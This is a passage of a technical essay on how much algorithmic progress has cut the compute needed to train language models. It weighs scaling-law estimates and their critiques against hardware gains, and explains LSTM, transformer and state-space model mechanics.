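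The starting point is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters P and its number of training tokens D. Ho and colleagues added a factor to each term that shrinks with time:

L = E + (A / P^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and it is set to zero in most versions of the equation because the data were too noisy to estimate it. A and B set the size of the errors from having too few parameters and too little data, respectively. The exponents α and β describe how quickly these errors fall as parameters or data increase, and a and b describe how quickly they fall each year with parameters and data held fixed.

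The ratio b/β converts years into data. A model from year Y trained on D tokens performs as well as a model from year Y₀ trained on D × e^((b/β)(Y − Y₀)) tokens, so "effective data" doubles every (β/b) × ln 2 years. The ratio a/α does the same for parameters. Training compute is proportional to P × D, so the two rates add up:

1/T = 1/T_P + 1/T_D

Here T_P and T_D are the doubling times for parameters and data, and T is the doubling time for compute. If better methods double both effective parameters and effective data every 16 months, they double effective compute every 8 months, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8 months.

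Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

These estimates are unsettled. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in the version Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS later in 2024, gives 6.1 months for the same preferred formula, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the estimates from many formulas gives 7.5 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. They say there is reason to be sceptical of the fast end, and their summary keeps the figure of about eight months.

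The best-known number from this work is a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, extrapolated by compounding a halving time of about 7.5 months over nine years. Small changes in the halving time make a large difference to the result. At 8.4 months the gain would be about 7,400-fold, and at 6.1 months over 200,000-fold. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. They also warn that some methods help only large models, so a model trained on a 22,000th of the compute should not be expected to match a 2014 model of ordinary size.

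Their measure also counts better training data as algorithmic progress. If a 2023 model needs fewer tokens than an earlier model to reach the same loss, the formula gives the same result whether the newer model learned more from each token or had better text.

### Objections to the fitted rate

The formula assumes that everyone who trained a model in the same year had equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the result. If developers with better methods also tend to use more data, the fit attributes some of the improvement from their methods to the data, so β comes out too high. Because the estimated rate of progress depends on b/β, progress then looks slower than it was. If they tend to use less data, β comes out too low and progress looks faster than it was.

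Whitfill proves this for a simplified formula that contains only the data term, and simulates it with the dates and dataset sizes that Ho and colleagues used. With true progress set at 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and the hidden quality of methods lowers the estimate to 16.5%, while a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 93%. The exact figures depend on how much Whitfill assumes developers differ.

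The correlation could be positive, because companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, or negative, because a company with better methods may be able to release the leading model without paying for more data. The main evidence that the fit overstates progress is that Ho and colleagues' β is about 0.04, while other researchers found about 0.37 in experiments that varied the amount of data and kept the methods fixed. If bias explained the whole gap, the fit would overstate the rate of progress about ninefold. The halving time would be over six years instead of 8.4 months, and a decade of algorithmic progress would save only a factor of three.

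Whitfill describes this as "very much a first-pass argument", since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. The ninefold correction also fits poorly with a comparison that Anson Ho makes in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Ho infers a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from how scores rise with compute in OpenAI's other models. One pair of models on one test isn't conclusive, but a threefold gain in a decade would be hard to reconcile with this result. Ho nonetheless calls Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to the 2024 paper.

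A more basic problem is the shortage of data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models improve so quickly that a benchmark soon becomes too easy to track progress over many years. Ho finds that published estimates, with their error bars, range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Simpler methods have the same problem. One is to pick a level of ability, plot the least compute any model needed to reach it by each date, and fit a line to the points. With few points, one unusual model can largely determine the slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies a 5¹²-fold gain in a year, or more than 200 million-fold. More likely, xAI used far more compute than it needed.

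Developers can also train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. A later model may then match an earlier one's score with much less compute but be less useful in practice, which would make the measured rate too high. Ho thinks this should lower estimates only slightly, because models trained this way do generalize to some extent, but does not quantify the effect. Benchmark-specific training is less of a concern for the 2024 paper, which measured prediction of ordinary text, than for recent work that relies on exam questions and programming tasks.

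Ho defends a fast rate on the grounds that different methods, with different weaknesses, mostly give a gain of several times a year. This is a reasonable argument against a rate close to zero, but weaker support for any particular number, because most of the methods use the same small group of models and would share any bias common to those models.

### Estimates for recent models

Ho's best guess in 2026 is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This is much faster than the 2024 estimate, partly because it also covers post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and to reason at length before it answers. The 2024 paper looked only at pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho admits that the guess "might change depending on the day", and that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend.

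Ho also finds the number hard to explain. About six years separate GPT-2 from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, so at 10 times a year, methods would have become a million times as efficient. The two designs do not seem different enough to account for that. Ho attributes much of the gain to better data and to a few methods that save more compute the larger the model is. Later sections cover both.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still faster estimate. It is by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after a model first reaches it. This can be faster than progress at the frontier because other developers already know that level of ability is possible and can train smaller models on the leading model's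 outputs.

Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, Scher drew a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes gives a nearly 60-fold reduction in compute per year, and the median gives 16-fold. The individual slopes range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold per year, and several rest on only two or three models. Overall, Scher expects a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

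When Scher published the estimate, one critic argued that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. The critic thought their developers had probably used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could easily beat them. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The average fell from 57 to 44 times a year, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The estimate also omits many leading models because their developers have not disclosed how much compute they used. Recent models may have been trained for the benchmarks, and many of them reason at length before answering, so part of the saving in training compute is offset by extra compute for each answer.

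*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives the slowest of the recent figures. Tadepalli studies whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement without more chips or people. That depends on how quickly a fixed task gets cheaper to run, so Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate based on falling inference prices, after removing the effect of better hardware, and splits the other half equally among three estimates of training efficiency.

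| Estimate | Gain per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inference prices at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Language models, 8.4-month halving (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Image classification, 9-month halving | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Language models, only gains that are the same at every scale | 1.1× | 1/6 |

Tadepalli averages the logarithms of these gains, which gives 2.5 times a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. The first three rows agree, which is encouraging because they come from different kinds of data. The last row is much lower because it leaves out all savings that grow with the size of the training run, and those savings are most of the total in the study it comes from. The pooled rate therefore partly averages different definitions of progress. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about this rate matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs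 combined.

### Algorithms against chips

The table below compares each estimate of algorithmic progress with hardware progress over the same length of time. Hernandez and Brown, like Ho and colleagues, used Moore's law for this comparison. It amounts to growth of 41% a year, almost the same as the 40% annual growth in speed per watt of the best chips at a fixed 16-bit precision. The last two columns use Dally's average growth rates for NVIDIA chips from 2012 to 2024, which include gains from the move to lower-precision numbers.

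| Algorithmic estimate | Period | Algorithms | Moore's law | NVIDIA speed per watt | NVIDIA speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 44× | 11× | 64× | 140× |
| Language models, 7.5-month halving (Ho and colleagues) | 2014–2023 | 22,000× | 23× | 210× | 600× |
| Language models, 8.4-month halving (Ho and colleagues) | 2014–2023 | 7,400× | 23× | 210× | 600× |
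| Language models, 14.3-month halving, slow end of the interval (Ho and colleagues) | 2014–2023 | 190× | 23× | 210× | 600× |
| Pooled estimate (Tadepalli) | one year | 2.5× | 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| Best guess, with post-training (Anson Ho, Epoch AI) | one recent year | 10× | 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| Catching up (Scher, MIRI) | one year, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.0× |

Algorithmic progress is faster than Moore's law in every comparison, and much faster for language models. At a halving time of 8.4 months, their algorithmic efficiency improves about 20,000-fold in a decade. That is over 600 times the 32-fold gain from Moore's law, but only 20 times Dally's 1000-fold gain.

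A factor of 20 is not reliable, because the algorithmic rate is uncertain. At the slow end of the confidence interval, algorithms improve more slowly than both of Dally's trends, and if Whitfill's ninefold correction were right, they would improve more slowly than Moore's law too. In image classification, the one case where researchers retrained the models, algorithms were already improving more slowly than hardware at Dally's average pace. That comparison is rough because NVIDIA's chips did not improve at a steady rate. Dally's figures also count all the gains from lower precision as hardware progress.

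The evidence from language models therefore suggests that algorithms, including better data, have more likely than not improved efficiency more than chips have. Image classification does not support the same conclusion when hardware progress is measured by Dally's measure instead of Moore's law. Except for inference prices, the algorithmic figures measure training compute, so they do not show how much less energy a model uses to answer a question.

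### Algorithms against the growth of compute

Developers have also used more compute. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would come to nearly ten-million-fold in a decade, far more than the 20,000-fold gain from algorithms at a halving time of 8.4 months. Epoch AI traces this growth to more chips, longer training runs and better chips, and finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar has therefore grown only about 1.4-fold a year, close to the measured improvement in the price of AI chips. Most of the growth came from higher spending, which makes models more capable but doesn't make them more efficient or bring a 1000-fold target closer.

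Ho and colleagues also attribute most of the gain to compute. Their text puts growth in physical compute from 2014 to 2023 at around a million-fold, while the chart in the conference version shows 17 million-fold. Because gains from compute and algorithms multiply, it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms. A 22,000-fold gain from algorithms then earns 42% of the credit by the first compute figure and 38% by the second. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a plain summary by the same team, describes the contribution of algorithms as roughly half that of compute.

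Ho and colleagues also divided the credit between particular pairs of models using Shapley values, a method from game theory. They started from the older model, switched each factor to its newer value in every possible order, and averaged how much each switch improved predicted performance. They conclude that 60% to 95% of the improvement came from larger models and more data, and 5% to 40% from better methods. The share for methods was highest among early models. In the conference version, it is about 44% between a recurrent network of 2012 and an LSTM of 2016, but only 7% between a transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. They think the share fell because spending on compute rose sharply, and they found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

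This check is not fully independent, because the Shapley values come from the fitted formula that Whitfill criticizes. If the formula overstates algorithmic progress, as the experimental values of β suggest, compute's share of the progress is even larger. Hernandez and Brown, whose figures do not depend on the formula, also found that compute contributed more than algorithms. They estimate that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute grew 300,000-fold in those years, which leaves a factor of 25 for algorithms, or about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale.

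Recent estimates of the algorithmic share are higher. Tadepalli uses 46% for the share of growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete that comes from algorithms, and calculates 40% and 52% from two other sources. Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, 10 times a year, would raise the share to about 60%, which would mean algorithms had overtaken compute. Part of the rise comes from counting post-training, which the 2024 paper left out.

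Most of the language-model estimates therefore support Chen and colleagues' statement that algorithms "rival or exceed" hardware scaling, if scaling means only better chips. If scaling also includes more chips, Ho and colleagues' 2024 results count against the statement, which then holds only if algorithms now improve efficiency more than fivefold each year.

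## From recurrent networks to attention

A fitted rate of progress does not show which inventions produced it. The most obvious candidate is the transformer, which Chen and colleagues give as an example of an algorithmic jump. A transformer layer performs more operations per token than the recurrent layer it replaced, so the transformer's efficiency does not come from doing less arithmetic. Its advantage seems to grow with the size of the training run.

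### One step of an LSTM

Before 2017 the standard recurrent network was the long short-term memory (LSTM). It represents each token as a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the network. From one token to the next it carries two more vectors of the same length, a memory c and an output h. For each new token it computes

f = σ(W₁x + U₁h′ + b₁)
i = σ(W₂x + U₂h′ + b₂)
o = σ(W₃x + U₃h′ + b₃)
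z = tanh(W₄x + U₄h′ + b₄)
c = f ⊙ c′ + i ⊙ z
h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

Here x is the vector for the current token, and h′ and c′ are the output and memory from the previous token. The matrices W and U and the vectors b are parameters. The function σ maps every number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The vectors f, i and o act as gates. Entry by entry, f sets how much of the old memory the network keeps, i sets how much of the new candidate z it adds, and o sets how much of the memory it outputs. If an entry of f stays near 1 and the matching entry of i stays near 0, the network carries the matching entry of the memory across many tokens almost unchanged.

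Nearly all the arithmetic is in the eight matrices. Each has d × d entries and needs one multiply-add per entry, so a layer performs about 8d² multiply-adds per token, or 8.4 million at a width of 1,024. This number is the same for the tenth token as for the ten-thousandth, because everything the network retains from earlier text has to fit into c and h.

### One transformer layer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the carried memory. In their design, the network turns each token's vector x into three new vectors, a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. It then compares the current token's query with the key of every token j up to that point:

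aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d_k) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d_k)

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

The weights aⱼ are positive and sum to 1, so the output is an average of the values, weighted toward tokens whose keys best match the query. Dividing by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps the dot products from growing with vector length. Vaswani and colleagues suspect that without this step, one weight would approach 1 and the others 0, leaving almost no gradient for training. The network runs several of these computations in parallel, in "heads" that each use a slice of the vector, and a fourth matrix W_O combines the results.

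A feed-forward part follows, which treats each token separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Its inner vector is usually four times as long as x. Each part has a residual connection, which adds the part's input to its output. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network also needs an encoding of each token's position.

The four attention matrices cost 4d² multiply-adds per token and the two feed-forward matrices cost 8d². Comparing one query with n keys costs nd, and averaging n values costs another nd. The total for a layer is

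12d² + 2nd

At a width of 1,024 and with 1,000 earlier tokens, this comes to 14.6 million multiply-adds, about 1.7 times the LSTM's figure. With 100,000 earlier tokens, it is 26 times the LSTM's figure, and nearly all of it comes from attention. When the model generates text, it also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens (the KV cache) and read them again for each new token.

Vaswani and colleagues write that self-attention takes less computation than recurrence whenever the number of tokens is smaller than the network's width, d. That is true of the second term, but their comparison leaves out the 12d² for the weight matrices.

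The rule that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter and token ignores the second term, which covers the attention products. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a model that writes code, calculates this term. For a text of S tokens and a layer of width d, the two attention products take 4Sd FLOP per token on the forward pass and about twice that on the backward pass, for a total of 12Sd. A token can only attend to earlier ones, which halves the figure to 6Sd per layer. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the same way but dropped the term because their texts of 1,024 tokens were much shorter than twelve times the width of most of their models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, note that two other groups count twice as many FLOP for attention, presumably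 because they don't halve the figure. At a width of 4,096, the attention products take as much compute as the rest of the layer once texts reach about 49,000 tokens.

### What the extra arithmetic buys

An LSTM cannot start on a token before it has finished the previous one, because every gate depends on h′, the previous hidden state. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 sequential steps, however many chips are available. During training, the whole text is available from the start, so a transformer can compute the queries, keys and values for all tokens at once, in a few large matrix multiplications. Developers can partly compensate for the LSTM's sequential steps by processing many texts in parallel, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many fit. Processing tokens in parallel raises utilization but does not reduce the number of operations, so a count of training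 FLOP does not capture the benefit.

Attention also shortens the path between distant tokens. For a word to affect a prediction 500 tokens later, an LSTM must preserve information about it through 500 updates, and during training the gradient must pass back through the same updates. A transformer layer connects the two positions in one step, regardless of distance. Vaswani and colleagues expected these shorter paths to make long-range dependencies easier to learn.

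"Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer on translation, scored by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. From English to German, the smaller transformer scored 27.3 after 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training. The best recurrent system, an ensemble that combined the predictions of several Google models, scored 26.3 with 55 times as much compute. A single Google model scored 24.6 with seven times the smaller transformer's compute. From English to French, the smaller transformer scored below the single Google model, but the larger transformer beat that model with a sixth of its compute. All these compute figures are estimates based on training time and GPU speed, so those for recurrent networks include time when the chips were partly idle.

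Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used this experiment to put the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 20 to 50. Both ends of that range come from comparisons with ensembles of convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring tokens, so the range isn't strictly an estimate of the gain over recurrence. They also suggested that the gain depends on scale, since earlier work on speech had found LSTMs more efficient than transformers at small sizes, but they did not train an LSTM themselves.

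### The transformer's lead at different scales

Gundlach and colleagues ran that comparison by training LSTMs and two kinds of transformer on the same web text, at a range of widths. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. One kind of transformer followed current practice, while a "retro" version had four components put back to roughly their 2017 form. The LSTM had a single layer and followed a well-regarded recipe from 2017. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates (the size of the training adjustments) at eleven widths and fitted a rule that set the rate for every model. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

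Their tests of single components used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each part of a layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
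| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions used in the feed-forward part | 1.17× |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Newer schedules for reducing the learning rate | under 1.05× |

None of these savings is large, and they overlap. If they multiplied, the four reversions in the retro transformer would have reduced its efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may perform far worse than it did in the Model T. Testing parts one at a time in a modern design therefore exaggerates what each one contributed.

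The modern transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale. It is 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a lower loss, which both architectures need more compute to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the two curves to the size of leading training runs and estimated a lead of 77-fold at 2017 compute and 352-fold at 2023 compute. Both estimates use the same transformer, so the 4.6-fold increase between them comes entirely from larger training runs.

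### Why the lead grows

For each architecture they fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute:

L − E = A × C^(−b)

They set the irreducible loss E at 1.9. The exponent b determines how fast the rest of the loss, the reducible part, falls as compute C grows. They found b = 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so ten times the compute removes about 14% of the LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of the transformer's.

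Now let the LSTM use compute C and the transformer C/f, and choose f so that the losses match:

A_LSTM × C^(−b_LSTM) = A_transformer × (C/f)^(−b_transformer)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = k × C^(1 − b_LSTM/b_transformer), with k = (A_LSTM/A_transformer)^(1/b_transformer)

The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute because the fitted exponents differ. The power of C is 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. The published coefficients (39.7 for the LSTM and 86.2 for the transformer) give a gain of about 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 340 at 10²² FLOP. Extended to lower compute, the formula makes the two architectures equal at around 10¹³ FLOP.

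The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that refinements since 2017 save a roughly constant share of compute at every scale. Switching the optimizer from plain gradient descent to AdamW hardly changed the exponent either. The small gap between the two transformers' exponents may be noise, but if real, it would add a factor of about 1.8 over six orders of magnitude of compute.

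### Rebalancing parameters and data

The second scale-dependent gain in their account comes from dividing compute better between model size and training data, rather than from a new component. Since C ≈ 6PD, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model or use more training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most of any increase in compute should go into model size, with P growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow about equally, a rule named after their model Chinchilla.

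The 2020 experiments went wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters of the output layer, which turns the final vector into a probability for each token. Porian and colleagues found that in small models this omission causes a large, systematic error in the count of operations, which inflates the exponent for model size. They and others also found that a fixed warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises, does not suit small models.

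How much the mistake costs follows from the formula the DeepMind team fitted:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/P^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a budget of 10²² FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.23. The formula's optimum is about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.14. A model with the optimal balance of parameters and tokens would reach 2.23 with only 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the correction cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.4. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels.

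The two rules nearly agree at around 10¹⁹ FLOP and diverge above that, so the gain grows with scale, reaching a factor of about 7 at 10²³ FLOP. It is doubtful, though, whether the gain should count as progress since 2012. Nobody followed Kaplan and colleagues' rule before they published it, so part of the gain comes from correcting a mistake that developers had made only two years earlier. The smaller model also takes less compute to run, a saving that is not included in training compute.

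### A total of 3,360

By multiplying the individual gains, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold increase in training efficiency by 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the rebalancing contributes 3.7. The remaining factor of about 2.6 is close to the product of the 1.33 for the later refinements and a twofold gain for mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. They take the twofold figure from the literature. In logarithmic terms, the switch to transformers and the rebalancing, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total gain.

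The 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from published models is about 6.5 times this total. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data or on how software splits text into tokens, either of which could explain part of the difference. The two studies agree more closely on the transformer itself. Ho and colleagues credit it with a gain of about 60-fold, close to the 77-fold lead at 2017 compute.

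### How good was the LSTM?

A stronger LSTM baseline may have been possible. The largest LSTM in the study has a width of 384 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The table that turns tokens into vectors, which is also used as the output layer, therefore has 19.3 million of the model's 20.5 million parameters. The recurrent layer has 8d², or 1.2 million, where d is the width. As a result, most of the LSTM's arithmetic goes into its output layer and very little into processing the text. The largest transformer is narrower, with a width of 256, but its 16 layers have about 16 million parameters in total.

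Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers, which did worse than one at every size. An experiment by Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, suggests why. They trained a plain LSTM with several layers and 608 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. Its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 2,418, which means that training had practically failed. With residual connections between the layers, perplexity fell to 35.5, and with a widening step like the transformer's feed-forward part, it fell to 26.0. A transformer with 407 million parameters reached 14.25 on the same data.

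Residual connections were known by 2016, and an LSTM can use them without attention. Some of the transformer's lead over a plain LSTM therefore comes from the architecture around attention, which makes deep networks trainable. The transformer was still well ahead of an LSTM with the same surrounding architecture. Beck and colleagues closed the rest of the gap only by redesigning the LSTM's gates and memory.

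*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study from Apple, points further in the same direction. It replaced attention in a transformer of about 7 billion parameters with a simplified LSTM. The resulting model had a perplexity of 9.16, against 9.55 for the transformer. To get round the sequential bottleneck in training, the researchers treated the updates for all tokens as one large system of equations, guessed a solution, and used Newton's method to improve the guess for every token at once. Three rounds were enough, and the procedure ran up to 665 times as fast as going token by token.

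Nobody could have trained this LSTM in 2017. Each memory entry depends only on its own past, which keeps the equations quick to solve, and the network has extra components from Mamba that were missing from the transformer used for comparison. Still, the result shows that a relative of the LSTM can keep pace with attention at a far larger scale than Gundlach and colleagues tested. Their 352-fold figure is best read as the gain over recurrent networks of the 2017 kind, and is weak evidence of how much attention achieved by itself.

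Tuning could also distort the comparison. The 2017 recipe included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not memorize a small dataset. With plenty of text, dropout only does harm, and removing it lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, which matches the transformer's lead at a loss of 5.3. Gundlach and colleagues found and corrected this setting, but another with a similar effect may remain. They also limited the LSTM's training signal to 32 tokens, while the transformer learned from texts of 128.

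They acknowledge the risk. Researchers long thought plain gradient descent would not work for transformers, until others showed that with very small batches of text it does nearly as well as other optimizers. Researchers spent years working out how best to scale transformers, and almost nobody has made the same effort for LSTMs.

### From 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP

A better-tuned LSTM would matter less if it shifted the curve without changing its slope, because the large figures depend on the difference in slope. Epoch AI objects that the study extrapolates that slope across about five orders of magnitude from a single set of experiments, in which the LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The slope may be different at larger scales.

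Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total of 3,360 depends on the gap between the two exponents. When they changed the gap by 25% in either direction and held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they did not hold that loss fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this overstates the uncertainty because it also changes the losses they measured. The statistical error of the fits is far smaller than 25%, so the main uncertainty comes from tuning, data and the assumption of a straight line. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current one.

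Other evidence on the slope is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. In machine translation, a 2022 comparison that included hybrids of the two found little difference in how fast loss fell with more data. The original translation results are the best check on the size of the gain, because they compare transformers with strong recurrent systems tuned for competition, at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The transformer's lead ranged from 7-fold over a single model with a worse score to 55-fold over an ensemble. The extrapolated 77 for the same year is somewhat above that range. A lead in the tens at 2017 scale seems well supported, but there is no comparable check on the 352 for 2023.

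### Progress relative to what?

If efficiency gains depend on scale, so does the rate of progress. Suppose a developer trains the same design, a modern mixture-of-experts transformer, with more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by 63% a year, even though the design hasn't changed, because the LSTM would need ever more extra compute to keep up. Relative to a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the design stays twice as efficient, so progress by that measure is zero.

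The twofold gain is only approximate. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, cites work in which the advantage of mixture of experts also grows with compute. If so, scale-dependent changes would make up an even larger part of the total.

Small models have gained much less from algorithmic progress. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total algorithmic gain of about 20-fold, less than their 32-fold estimate for hardware. Dally's average growth rates imply that the speed of NVIDIA chips rose about 700-fold per watt and 2,400-fold per chip over the eleven years from 2012. At the scale of leading models in 2023, the 3,360-fold gain from algorithms exceeds both hardware figures, but the low end of the anchored range, 485-fold, exceeds neither. Chen and colleagues' claim that algorithmic gains rival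 those from hardware can therefore hold for the largest models and fail for small ones.

Forethought uses the larger totals from the paper's first version to estimate what this means for the pace of discovery. Given how leading training runs actually grew, efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. Past rates would therefore be a poor guide to future ones if training runs stopped growing. Forethought adds that past rates could overstate or understate future progress, since runs much larger than today's might favour algorithms that show no advantage at any scale researchers have yet tried.

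## From attention to state-space models

A transformer needs more arithmetic and memory for each new token as the text gets longer. State-space models, the newest architecture that Chen and colleagues cite as an algorithmic jump, return to the fixed-size memory of a recurrent network. Unlike an LSTM, they don't have to be trained one token at a time, because their update is linear.

### A linear recurrence

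A state-space model treats each entry of the token vector, or channel, as a sequence of single numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. For each channel it carries a state h, a list of N numbers, and computes

h_t = A·h_(t−1) + B·x_t
y_t = C·h_t

The matrix A sets how much of the old state remains, B sets how the new input enters the state, and C turns the state into the output y. In most designs A is diagonal, so each number in the state shrinks by its own factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9, an input from ten tokens ago counts for 35% of its original value.

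If A, B and C are the same for every token, the output is a weighted sum of past inputs:

y_t = CB·x_t + CAB·x_(t−1) + CA²B·x_(t−2) + …

The weights depend only on how long ago each input came, so the sum is a convolution, which chips can compute for all tokens at once. Early state-space models used the convolution in training and the step-by-step update when generating.

Early state-space models did well on audio but poorly on text, where a word's importance depends on the word itself and not only on how far back it appears. Gu and Dao (2023) showed this in *Mamba* with an artificial task in which a network had to copy certain tokens scattered at random among filler. A network with a fixed update got 18.3% right, and letting the update depend on the input raised accuracy to 97.0%.

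### Selective updates

Mamba calculates B, C and a step size Δ from the current token. The factor that multiplies the old state becomes exp(ΔA), where A is negative. A large Δ brings this factor close to 0, which clears the state and writes in the current token. A small Δ brings it close to 1, so the state stays as it was and the token has almost no effect. In the simplest case, with one number per channel, Gu and Dao prove that the update becomes

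g_t = σ(w·x_t + b)
h_t = (1 − g_t)·h_(t−1) + g_t·x_t

This is close to an LSTM's gate, except that g_t depends only on the current token and not on the previous output.

Gu and Dao tested the parts of this design on models with about 350 million parameters. Perplexity was 10.93 with a fixed update, 9.81 when only Δ depended on the input, and 8.71 when B and C did too. Selectivity also makes a larger state worthwhile. Raising N from 1 to 16 lowered perplexity from 9.88 to only 9.81 with fixed B and C, but from 9.73 to 8.71 with selective B and C, while adding about 1% more parameters.

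### The parallel scan

A selective model can't use the convolution, because the weights now differ from token to token. Gu and Dao instead used a parallel scan. Each step turns the state h into ah + b, where a is the factor for that token and b its input. Two steps in a row give

a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

The result has the same form as a single step, so the chip can merge neighbouring tokens into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on. For 1,024 tokens, this takes 10 rounds, plus about 10 more to fill in the states in between, instead of 1,024 steps. This doesn't work for an LSTM because its state passes through σ and tanh, and two such steps don't combine into one simple step.

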